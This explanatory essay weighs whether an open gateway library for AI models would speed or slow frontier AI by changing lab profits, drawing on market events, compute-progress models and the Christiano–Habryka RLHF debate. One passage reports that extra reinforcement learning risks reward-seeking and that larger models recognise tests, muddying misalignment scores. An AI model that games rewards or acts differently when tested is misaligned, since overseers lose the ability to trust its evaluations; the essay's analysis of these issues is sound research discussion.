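If a lab expects its rival to upgrade, matching the upgrade only lets it keep its customers. Those customers are worth $2 million a day without the library, but nothing above the cost of computing with it. Easy switching therefore gives a lab more reason to pull ahead and less reason to keep up. Aghion and colleagues argue that when competition is mild, most rivals are level and earn comfortable profits, so more competition pushes them to innovate. When competition is intense, rivals soon separate, and many industries end up with a leader and a follower discouraged from catching up.

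OpenAI and Anthropic look like evenly matched rivals. TechCentral.ie reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A lab that earns most of its revenue from recent models can hardly stop developing new ones. Other companies look more like followers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) identifies five companies able to spend billions of dollars on a leading model and concludes that three of them are having little success despite the spending.

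The followers have not all behaved as the theory predicts. xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, which looks like a follower scaling back, although it also planned a big expansion elsewhere. Meta responded to falling behind by offering researchers enormous salaries and making frontier AI a higher priority. Advertising revenue paid for this, so Meta didn't need its AI models to earn back the cost.

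The British study can't show where the AI industry lies on the curve. Its firms were not spending sums comparable to their annual sales on computing capacity, and the theory assumes that a firm can always fund profitable research. Dukakis's argument assumes the opposite, that labs may not get the money they need. Patents are also a poor proxy for training runs, and later studies have not always found the same shape. Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data.

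Companies that release open models seem to accept low profits on purpose. Jamison and Yu used data from Hugging Face to estimate that a developer's immediate benefits from opening a model are less than half the immediate costs. They explain the difference by what the developer learns later, since outsiders who adapt and use the model reveal how to improve the next one. The estimates are preliminary, depend on assumed costs, and cover only a short period. If this explanation is right, low profits today won't deter such a company much, and a free fine-tuning library would help it by giving it more outsiders to learn from.

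### After DeepSeek R1

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, investors feared that if a Chinese company could train a strong model cheaply, labs would need far fewer chips. As a result, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost about 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, on 27 January.

Spending rose instead. Within two weeks Google and Amazon had announced larger capital budgets than in 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, capital spending by the big cloud companies grew about 70% over the year, and OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Growth in chip sales has not visibly slowed either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

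After R1, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and promised on X to "pull up some releases". This fits the idea that firms speed up to escape competition. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at the end of January, but it had announced that date in December, so this is not evidence that R1 sped up its releases. In June OpenAI cut the price of its larger o3 model by 80%, but by then it also faced strong closed models from Google and Anthropic.

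Prices fell without depriving the labs of revenue. The investment research firm Morningstar, as quoted by TechCentral.ie, estimates that the cost of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance dropped 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. But Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about thirteen times that of the previous twelve, as customers upgraded to newer models and used far more.

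This episode is evidence against the simple claim that a strong open model makes labs spend less. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without R1, because spending was already rising steeply and the companies might have raised it even more without it. R1 may also have increased demand by making reasoning models familiar to the public, in which case its release pushed investment both up and down.

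### After Kimi K3

The market's reaction to Kimi K3 was much milder. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4% on 17 July 2026. Ji and Pedone say in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that the release added to a sell-off already under way. They also report Morgan Stanley's estimate that the largest technology companies could spend over $1 trillion in 2027.

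Chip shares fell too, though investors may have been wrong to sell. K3 is very large, and Max Weinbach, an analyst whom Ji and Pedone interviewed, estimates that suitable hardware costs $4 million to $6 million per rack. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) therefore argues that the excitement was good for Nvidia's shareholders and bad for the labs. Open models may reduce the income of the companies that train frontier models and shift some of that money to the companies that sell chips to everybody, without reducing the number of chips in the world.

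OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. It is unknown how much K3 contributed to these cuts, because the two companies were also competing hard with each other, and a cut in the same month as K3's release could have been planned for some time.

Anthropic's spending on computing reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third, when K3 appeared. Part of the last increase came from the expensive short-term capacity, and much of the rest from contracts Anthropic had signed before July. Its purchase commitments also rose, from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in late 2026. Anthropic signed some of those before K3 as well, but it would have had little reason to keep adding to them if it expected open models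 to ruin its business.

Release dates are harder to interpret, because outsiders rarely know what a lab had planned. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. If the delay was real, pressure from K3 was not strong enough to prevent it.

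The delay also points to a drawback of low profits that Dukakis's plan leaves out. Anthropic could afford to wait because it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and a growing business. A lab running out of money would find it much harder to go six weeks without progress.

According to Semafor, labs might also respond by no longer selling their best models and instead using them privately to run their own software businesses. Rivals could then no longer train on the models' answers, a technique called distillation, but outsiders could no longer examine the most capable systems either. No lab has done this yet.

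### The fall in AI shares that autumn

AI shares fell much further in November than they had in July. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq dropped 5.5% on 5 November and stood about 12% below its October record. That record came about three months after K3, so investors had evidently recovered from the shock of the release. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

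Other reports suggest that some companies had rented too much computing capacity. 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, a Chinese-language account of several American stories, reports that AI firms had begun to resell capacity they regretted renting and that prices for multi-year rental contracts had dropped sharply. Yet indexes of chip rental prices stayed fairly stable. That could mean the industry had enough demand but some of the chips were held by firms that didn't need them, although most of the index data come from smaller cloud companies.

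One item in the account does support the profit argument. Data from OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp showed total spending on AI levelling off, partly because use had not grown enough to make up for lower token prices. If that continues, chip owners will take longer to earn back what they spent. The account also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was having trouble raising money even after it lowered its target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

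This is the closest match so far to the sequence Dukakis described, in which cheap and interchangeable models lower expected profits and investors hold back. But OpenAI was raising money while share prices were falling, a new Congress was threatening limits on data centres, and its largest rival was selling shares to the public. Any of these could explain the difficulty. Even if cheap models were the main cause, $20 billion is a large sum for a company that planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year.

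### How much computing a training run needs

Even if a lab had less money, its next model might arrive nearly on time. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations, and often considerably fewer, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

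A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $210 million, assuming it uses Nvidia's H100 chips at $3 an hour. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% of that speed the run would take about 69 million chip-hours. Anthropic spends nearly fifty times the cost of this run on computing in a quarter, so most of its computing must go to other things, mainly serving customers, running experiments and training models that it doesn't release. A modest fall in profits would not stop a lab from paying for a run of this size.

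Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, but a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up even if training runs don't grow much, because AI systems are taking over more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. But he and Kaplan both treat computing power as essential to that research, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource". Researchers need chips to test their ideas for better algorithms.

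Published data on the labs' models support Kaplan's point that a bigger training run is not the only way to get a better model. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* summarises his comparison of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, with scores on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The gains of o1 and o3 over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning on top of similar pretraining.

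Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that other techniques mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has created, and that models with a loss below 0.8 have shown striking new abilities in mathematics and hacking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's loss improved unusually fast in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing. If Pachocki is right, money matters more than Kaplan's figures suggest, but a funding shortfall in 2026 might make little difference to a lab's models until 2028.

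### How much slower a poorer lab would be

A simple formula gives a sense of scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, by people or by AI, and C is the computing power used for experiments. Each input is worth less without the other, since researchers without chips can't find out which of their ideas work. With labour unchanged, cutting C by half multiplies the speed by 0.5^0.45, or 0.73, so a year's progress takes about 16 months.

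AI systems that do research also need chips. If a lab had to cut their work by the same proportion as its experiments, and human researchers contributed nothing, research would slow by that same proportion.

| Cut in research computing | Time for a year's progress if labour is unchanged | Time if research labour falls equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 months | 13.3 months |
| 30% | 14.1 months | 17.1 months |
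| 50% | 16.4 months | 24 months |

A lab that lost a tenth of its revenue and cut research by the same proportion would lose two to six weeks of progress a year. Greenblatt's exponents are estimates, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on them. A lab could also protect research by spending less on free users or marketing.

METR estimates that the pace of progress recently doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR based this estimate on unusual access to Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic must also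 have increased its research computing to keep its faster researchers supplied, which would bring the share due to AI below half. He takes this as a reason to regulate research computing, but it is equally a reason to think that a real shortage of money would slow a lab down.

The formula may understate that effect, because algorithms and computing are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that different assumptions could change some such estimates nearly tenfold. Many improvements work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in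 a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. In that example, a lab that could afford only the small run would miss most of the gain even if it knew the algorithm.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in computing also produces algorithmic progress. From this assumption and the fact that computing and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the paper derives a model in which the two growth rates are proportional. If task length had been doubling every four months and the growth rate of computing halved, task length would double every eight months. The assumption rules out the scenario McCandlish expects, in which AI systems improve algorithms quickly without much more computing.

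Comparing rich and poor labs gives some evidence of how much money speeds up training. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs only six to seven months behind. This gap may understate the effect of money, because it is small partly as a result of followers learning from the leaders' models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind.

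If followers get about half of their position from the leaders, slowing the leaders by cutting their profits would also slow the followers, who would not simply overtake them. The frontier as a whole slows most when the leaders are the ones short of money. But Chinese labs would also have a smaller gap to close, and ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose part of their lead if their computing or methods are limited.

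A shortage of money could also change how labs train. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which risks more reward-seeking. A lab that couldn't afford a larger pretrained model might make the same choice if the extra reinforcement learning cost less. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with larger pretraining have recently shown less misaligned behaviour. The misalignment score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan adds that larger models recognise tests more often, which makes the scores harder to trust.

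## How the size and sign of indirect effects are estimated

Greenblatt's formula implies that a lab that cuts its research computing by a tenth loses a few weeks of progress a year. To apply this to her library, the programmer would also need to know how much the library changes the labs' revenue and how much of that change reaches their research budgets. Nobody has measured this whole chain of effects for any tool, but people worried about AI safety have estimated similar ones. The most detailed attempt came out of an argument about ChatGPT in early 2023.

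### The argument over ChatGPT

From 2017 to 2020 Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers that would rate highly. Christiano saw this as a first step towards better ways of supervising AI. His critics said that RLHF made models more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous models closer. Critics of open tools make the same complaint.

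Christiano replied that RLHF had not yet mattered much to anyone's revenue and that other people would have developed it once it did. He guessed that his work had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who posts on LessWrong, thought this estimate was far too low. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier and had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka estimated that it had led to about $10 billion in extra investment in AI research. He credited most of its success to RLHF, the only substantial difference he saw between ChatGPT and GPT-3. When he learned that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

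Christiano had other explanations for ChatGPT's success. It was easy to access, it behaved like an assistant, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same effect by training the model on examples of good conversations, without ratings.

Some evidence arrived within weeks, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that RLHF was what made a chatbot fit to sell. Another commenter blamed poor data, because the Bing chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. This evidence rests on a guess about Microsoft's methods, so it can't settle how much RLHF contributed.

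They also disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought people would eventually have discovered how good the models were, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He therefore preferred to estimate how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If ChatGPT led companies to invest an extra $30 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect four months later, then ChatGPT caused $10 billion of extra investment in total, however large the AI industry later became.

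### Whether the causes add up

Christiano's main objection was that Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain far too much. If ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion of investment, then GPT-3, OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the supply of good chips must all be credited with large sums too. He wrote that the causes together should account for 100% of the variation in AI investment, not 100,000%.

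Habryka tried to show that his figure passed this test. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. On these guesses, products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that. He thought this share was reasonable for the most successful AI product of recent years.

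Christiano then pointed out an error in his own objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up rather than their typical effects, because some causes push investment up while others push it down. A variance is the square of a typical deviation. If AI investment typically deviates from its expected level by $100 billion, the variance is 100², or 10,000. A cause that typically moves investment by $10 billion contributes 10², or 100, so there is room for a hundred such causes instead of ten. By the same rule, ChatGPT would account for 4% of Habryka's product-related variation at the lower end of his range and less than 1% at the upper end.

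The check is still useful against very large claims. The same $100 billion deviation leaves room for only four independent causes of $50 billion each. But the check can only limit how many causes of a given size are plausible. It can't show that any particular cause had its claimed effect, and it works less well when causes depend on each other, as ChatGPT and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI plainly did.

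Much of the disagreement turned out to be about the size of total AI investment. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka defined it, and he readily accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2% to 5%. Another commenter thought the total was inflated. If four technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI, and every $300,000 salary needed another $600,000 of equipment and other capital, each company would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI. The commenter guessed that the large companies would spend about $50 billion between them. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 20% of that.

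### Turning money into weeks

Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% increase in investment would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks if it were sustained, and by less than a week if it lasted only one year. That is about three days for each sustained 1% increase.

A little arithmetic shows where a figure of this size could come from. If investment multiplies by g each year, raising it by a fraction x puts it where it would otherwise have been

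ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

years later. When investment doubles every year, 1% more is worth about five days. When it quadruples, as Anthropic's spending on computing has done, 1% is worth two and a half days, and at the 70% annual growth of the big cloud companies' capital spending it is worth nearly seven. These figures assume that progress depends only on money. If progress also needs skilled people and time for experiments, extra money brings it forward by less. Christiano listed several such complications, including diminishing returns and whether growth in investment feeds on itself.

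Habryka weighted the money that ChatGPT attracted differently. He had long guessed that a dollar spent on research aimed at general AI speeds up general AI ten times as much as a dollar spent on AI applications. He expected a good part of the money to go to general AI, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. He also worried about the small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and about the number of new companies in the race.

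| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | 2% to 5% at most | about $10 billion, or 2% to 5% |
| Extra weight for money aimed at general AI | none | three to five times |
| Time by which ChatGPT brought general AI closer | one to four weeks | eight to sixteen weeks |

Habryka and Christiano began by calling each other's figures unreasonable and ended up about a factor of four to eight apart. Most of the remaining gap came from Habryka's extra weight and his concern about the race, and neither of them had data on either. Christiano also thought that bringing the public's discovery of AI forward by a week did little harm in 2023 and might even help. That judgement depends on how much of the lost time is regained later and how valuable it is then, so a firm estimate of the weeks lost would not have settled whether ChatGPT raised or lowered risk.

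A commenter in a related debate about slowing AI down objected to this way of reasoning, saying it is a big leap from a product coming out some months early to transformative AI arriving that much earlier. Christiano's estimate allows for this objection by converting an unknown number of months for the product into weeks for general AI. The objection applies to any estimate that counts a tool's full head start as time gained toward general AI.

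### A model of a six-week delay

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how soon AI might automate its own development, now estimate indirect effects with a computer model. In December 2026 they applied it to Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 6% of the training delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

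*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) measures AI progress by effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Using ten times as many chips therefore counts the same as making the algorithms ten times as efficient. To estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to take over all of a lab's coding, the forecasters extend METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

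Next, the model calculates how fast software improves from the lab's human and AI labour and the computing power it has for experiments. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but better AI adds to the labour that finds them. Once AI can do all the coding, the model also tracks the AI's "research taste", meaning how well it chooses and interprets experiments. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities and report the median result.

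Given this structure, a small figure for the pretraining delay is unsurprising. In most of the runs, more than half of the progress towards general AI comes from software, and Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its existing models can keep helping with experiments during the six weeks, and the next training run can use any algorithms the company finds in the meantime.

Lifland's results for waiting periods support this explanation. During a waiting period, a company may not use a new model for its own AI research, which interrupts the loop in which AI improves AI. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, if applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two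 months and the second by three and a half to five months. A short interruption to every generation of models thus causes more delay than a single longer interruption to pretraining.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling the six-week delay "very substantial" compared with the gaps between American labs, which are rarely more than a few months. Six weeks can be a large part of a company's lead and still have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

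#### Why the model may understate delays

The usual version of the model applies today's software efficiency to all the computing a lab has ever used for training. A better algorithm then improves the results of old training runs as well as new ones. In reality, a lab benefits from a new algorithm only by using computing power to train with it. The model therefore underestimates how much a lab loses by missing a month of training.

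One analyst changed the model to correct this and looked at a larger shock, in which a company loses nine-tenths of its research computing. Progress became about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight times. If the same relationship held for small cuts, a lasting loss of 10% would make progress about 8% slower, which means losing about a month a year. Lower profits would act much more like this lasting loss than like a six-week delay, because a lab short of money has fewer chips for both experiments and training until the money returns.

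A pause also leaves behind algorithms the lab has discovered but not yet used. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examined a limit on how good pretraining may become. They warn that unused algorithms could leak to rivals, or let a company that abandoned the limit catch up quickly with the original trend. They still favour the limit, because unused algorithms make a delay harmful only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained. A shortage of money should leave fewer unused algorithms, since it cuts the experiments that find them.

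#### How far the result depends on the model

The model by Whitfill and colleagues, which ties growth in task length to growth in computing, rests on different assumptions. They write the length of task that AI can complete as Y = F(A·C), where C is training computing and A is the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where E is computing spent on experiments, λ says how much the experiments help, and β says how quickly ideas become harder to find. After a while, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments both keep a constant share of computing, the growth rate of Y is

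γ · (1 + λ/β) · (growth rate of computing),

where γ is the percentage increase in task length from 1% more training computing with the same algorithms. Human and AI researchers do not appear in the formula at all.

They checked whether γ is constant by comparing small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups of models, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the models were trained. Returns seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't regard the evidence as decisive.

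They then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. This moved the projected arrival of AI that can do a month-long task with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. These dates are outdated because the researchers relied on a trend in which task length doubled every seven months, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. But the relationship between computing and progress doesn't depend on the dates.

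The estimated effects range from days to years partly because a lasting slowdown in spending is a much bigger change than a six-week delay, and partly because the models treat software differently. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, software can't advance faster unless computing does, while in most runs of the AI Futures Model, software provides most of the progress. Anyone estimating the effect of lower profits has to choose between these assumptions before seeing any data on profits.

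The AI Futures forecasters acknowledge that only some of their model's inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. When they replaced their earlier model, their median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mostly because they had changed how the model works rather than because of new evidence.

A model may be wrong by years about when dangerous AI will arrive and still correctly estimate that the delay changes that date by days. An error that shifts the date equally with and without the delay cancels out when forecasters compare the two forecasts. An error in the share of progress that comes from software does not cancel out, because the effect of the delay depends on that share.

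### A worked estimate for one library

We can estimate the effect of a gateway library in four steps using Christiano's conversion. All the inputs except the conversion are invented.

Suppose the programmer's library, once widely used, affects customers who provide 10% of the frontier labs' revenue. They move 5% of their spending to cheaper models, but the library also leads to new spending on frontier models worth 3% of the same amount. The labs' revenue falls by 10% × (5% − 3%), or 0.2%. If half of a change in revenue reaches investment, investment falls by 0.1%. If each 1% fall in investment delays dangerous AI by three days, it arrives 0.3 days later, or about seven hours.

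If the library diverts 3% and adds 5%, all the other steps stay the same and dangerous AI arrives 0.3 days sooner.

| Spending diverted from frontier models | New spending on frontier models | Change in frontier revenue | Effect on arrival of dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1% | −0.6% | 0.9 days later |
| 5% | 3% | −0.2% | 0.3 days later |
| 4% | 4% | none | none |
| 3% | 5% | +0.2% | 0.3 days sooner |
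| 1% | 7% | +0.6% | 0.9 days sooner |

The weakest inputs are the amounts diverted and added, because they determine the sign and nobody has measured either for a tool. The 5% diversion alone would delay dangerous AI by 0.75 days, and the 3% of new spending alone would bring it 0.45 days closer. The estimate is the small difference between these effects, so a modest error in either can reverse its sign. Data from model markets don't help much, because they show little diversion from closed models up to early 2026 and a rapid move to open ones afterwards.

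The share of a revenue change that reaches investment is almost as uncertain. It may be close to zero for a lab with Anthropic's cash reserve, at least for some years. It could also be negative for a time, if easier switching made a lab spend more to get ahead of its rival. The effect in every row of the table would then reverse.

The conversion into days is a guess that Christiano made in a comment in 2023, when AI investment was much smaller. Since then progress has sped up, and AI systems do much more of the research. Three days is too many if progress now depends less on money, but it may be too few if AI researchers are short of chips. Habryka's weight for money aimed at general AI would also multiply the result by three to five, because he thought such money went to frontier labs. These doubts mainly affect the size of the effect. Its direction is uncertain because the amounts of diversion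 and new spending are uncertain.

The calculation also treats the change in revenue as permanent and entirely due to the library. If someone else would soon have published an equally good one, the effect is much smaller than 0.3 days, whatever its sign.

Even so, 0.3 days is not obviously negligible next to the other estimates. It is about a tenth of the AI Futures figure for Anthropic's six-week delay, and it would have come from a tool that one person wrote. But only a very successful library would affect a tenth of the frontier labs' revenue.

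### Asking other people

When the numbers don't settle whether an indirect effect raises or lowers risk, one option is to rely on the overall judgement of informed people. Ajeya Cotra made such a judgement in 2023 at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work. She wanted to pay researchers to measure what systems built on language models could do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer, because good measurements can reveal commercial uses and help researchers improve their designs. But she thought the benefits were greater, since the measurements might persuade people that powerful AI was near and let companies and governments tie precautions to what AI could do.

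Before going ahead with the funding, Cotra sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and 30 replied. The main question was whether the funding would be positive or negative overall, ignoring other uses of the money and effort.

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
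| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Of the 30 people who replied, 25 favoured the programme, though more than half of those 25 only leaned that way. Their answers were about one programme of measurement and don't show that they thought speeding up AI was harmless. When asked for their first instinct, 16 were in favour and 11 felt torn. If all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, supporters would still have been a bare majority, 25 of 47.

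Some respondents let Cotra publish their reasons. Nate Soares answered "no idea". He saw a good chance that such tests would give a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for responding once they revealed dangerous abilities. He would have preferred immediate limits on capabilities. Habryka leaned positive but thought it depended on the projects. A $5 million training run on many game environments seemed bad to him, while fine-tuning runs under $1 million were probably good. Daniel Kokotajlo was positive, but put the chance that Cotra had something better to do at about 50%.

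Asking experts has limits that a larger sample wouldn't remove. Cotra chose whom to ask, although she tried to include different schools of thought and invited suggestions. She also sent them her own account of the risks and benefits and told them which way she leaned. The experts had no better data than anyone else on how much measurement speeds up AI. If they all relied on the same few guesses, their agreement would add little evidence beyond those guesses. However, 25 of 30 rated the independence of their own views at four or five out of five.

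#### The unilateralist's curse

Cotra ran the survey mainly to guard against the unilateralist's curse. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave this name to a problem that arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates whether the action would do good, and some estimates are too high by chance. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the action happens too often.

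Suppose publishing a tool has a true value of −1 on some scale, and each developer's estimate of that value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publishing is beneficial. If five developers could each publish the tool, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. If the five voted instead and published only when a majority was in favour, the chance of publishing would fall to about 3%.

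The vote helps only because the five errors are independent. It would not correct a shared mistake, such as a wrong belief that diversion always exceeds new spending. Errors can also stop good projects, because if any one person can veto a project, the most pessimistic person decides.

In Cotra's survey, 29 of the 30 respondents would not have voted to stop the funding. A developer can upload a library to PyPI without consulting anyone. But the unilateralist's curse matters less for a tenth gateway library than for a new kind of attack framework.

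### Acting when the sign is unknown

Even an effect of a few hours could matter to the programmer's decision. Suppose that delaying dangerous AI by a year would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point (an invented figure). A delay of 0.3 days would then cut the risk by about eight in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save about 66,000 lives on average, far more than any direct benefit a gateway library could plausibly have. If the amounts of diverted and new spending were swapped, the library would instead cause about 66,000 deaths on average.

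Philosophers call this kind of difficulty cluelessness. In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished a simple form from a complex one. Helping a stranger across the road is an example of the simple form. It changes the timing of many later events, and so who is eventually born, and some of those people may do great harm or great good. But there is no more reason to expect harm than good, so Greaves thinks these possibilities cancel out and one can sensibly ignore them.

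Complex cluelessness arises when there are definite reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. One of Greaves's examples is a charity that saves lives cheaply but also affects the size of the population, which may have good or bad effects for a long time. The programmer's case is of this kind because her library will predictably both cut the labs' margins and bring them customers, and she has no good reason to assume that these effects cancel.

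One way to represent such ignorance is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The table of invented cases for the library would then stand for a set of reasonable opinions, from 0.9 days later to 0.9 days sooner, and publishing would look better on some and worse on others. Some philosophers conclude that either choice is permissible. Others think the programmer may decide by the effects she can assess, such as the time she saves small firms or the keys an attacker might steal. A critic can reply that this ignores the larger part of what is at stake merely because it is hard to estimate.

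Sceptics of long causal chains have a reason for giving the indirect effects less weight. Suppose that an argument has five steps, such as from tool to switching, then to margins, to investment, to training and to risk. At each step there is an 80% chance that the effect has the expected direction, and the steps are independent. Two mistakes cancel each other, so the probability that the whole chain has the expected direction is

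(1 + 0.6^5) / 2,

or about 54%. That is scarcely better than a coin toss, although every step looks likely. A three-step argument would reach 61%. A chain also loses strength at each step where only part of the effect passes on, as when half a change in revenue reached investment.

This reasoning counts equally against Dukakis's hope of slowing the labs and the fear of speeding them up. It needs care, because some steps are more doubtful than others. A gateway library almost certainly makes switching easier, but the link from margins to training is very uncertain.

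Christiano and Habryka had conflicting rules of thumb to fall back on. Christiano thought it generally unwise to delay AI by declining to make it do what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code to keep taxes painful, so that the public would resist new ones. Habryka thinks slowing AI down is generally good, and he is not persuaded that people now are better placed to handle its arrival than people later would be. The programmer would publish her library if she followed Christiano's rule, but she would hesitate if she followed Habryka's.

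The programmer could also try to narrow the uncertainty before deciding on a second version. She could ask users what they did before they adopted her gateway library, which would give some evidence about diversion and new spending. If all the firms spent equal amounts, she would need nearly 800 replies to tell 5% from 3% with the usual 95% confidence. Firms differ enormously in how much they spend, so she would probably need many more, and some would misremember or guess what they would have done without the library. Even good answers would only improve the inputs about customers. She would still have the same doubts about how labs use their money and what a day's delay is worth.
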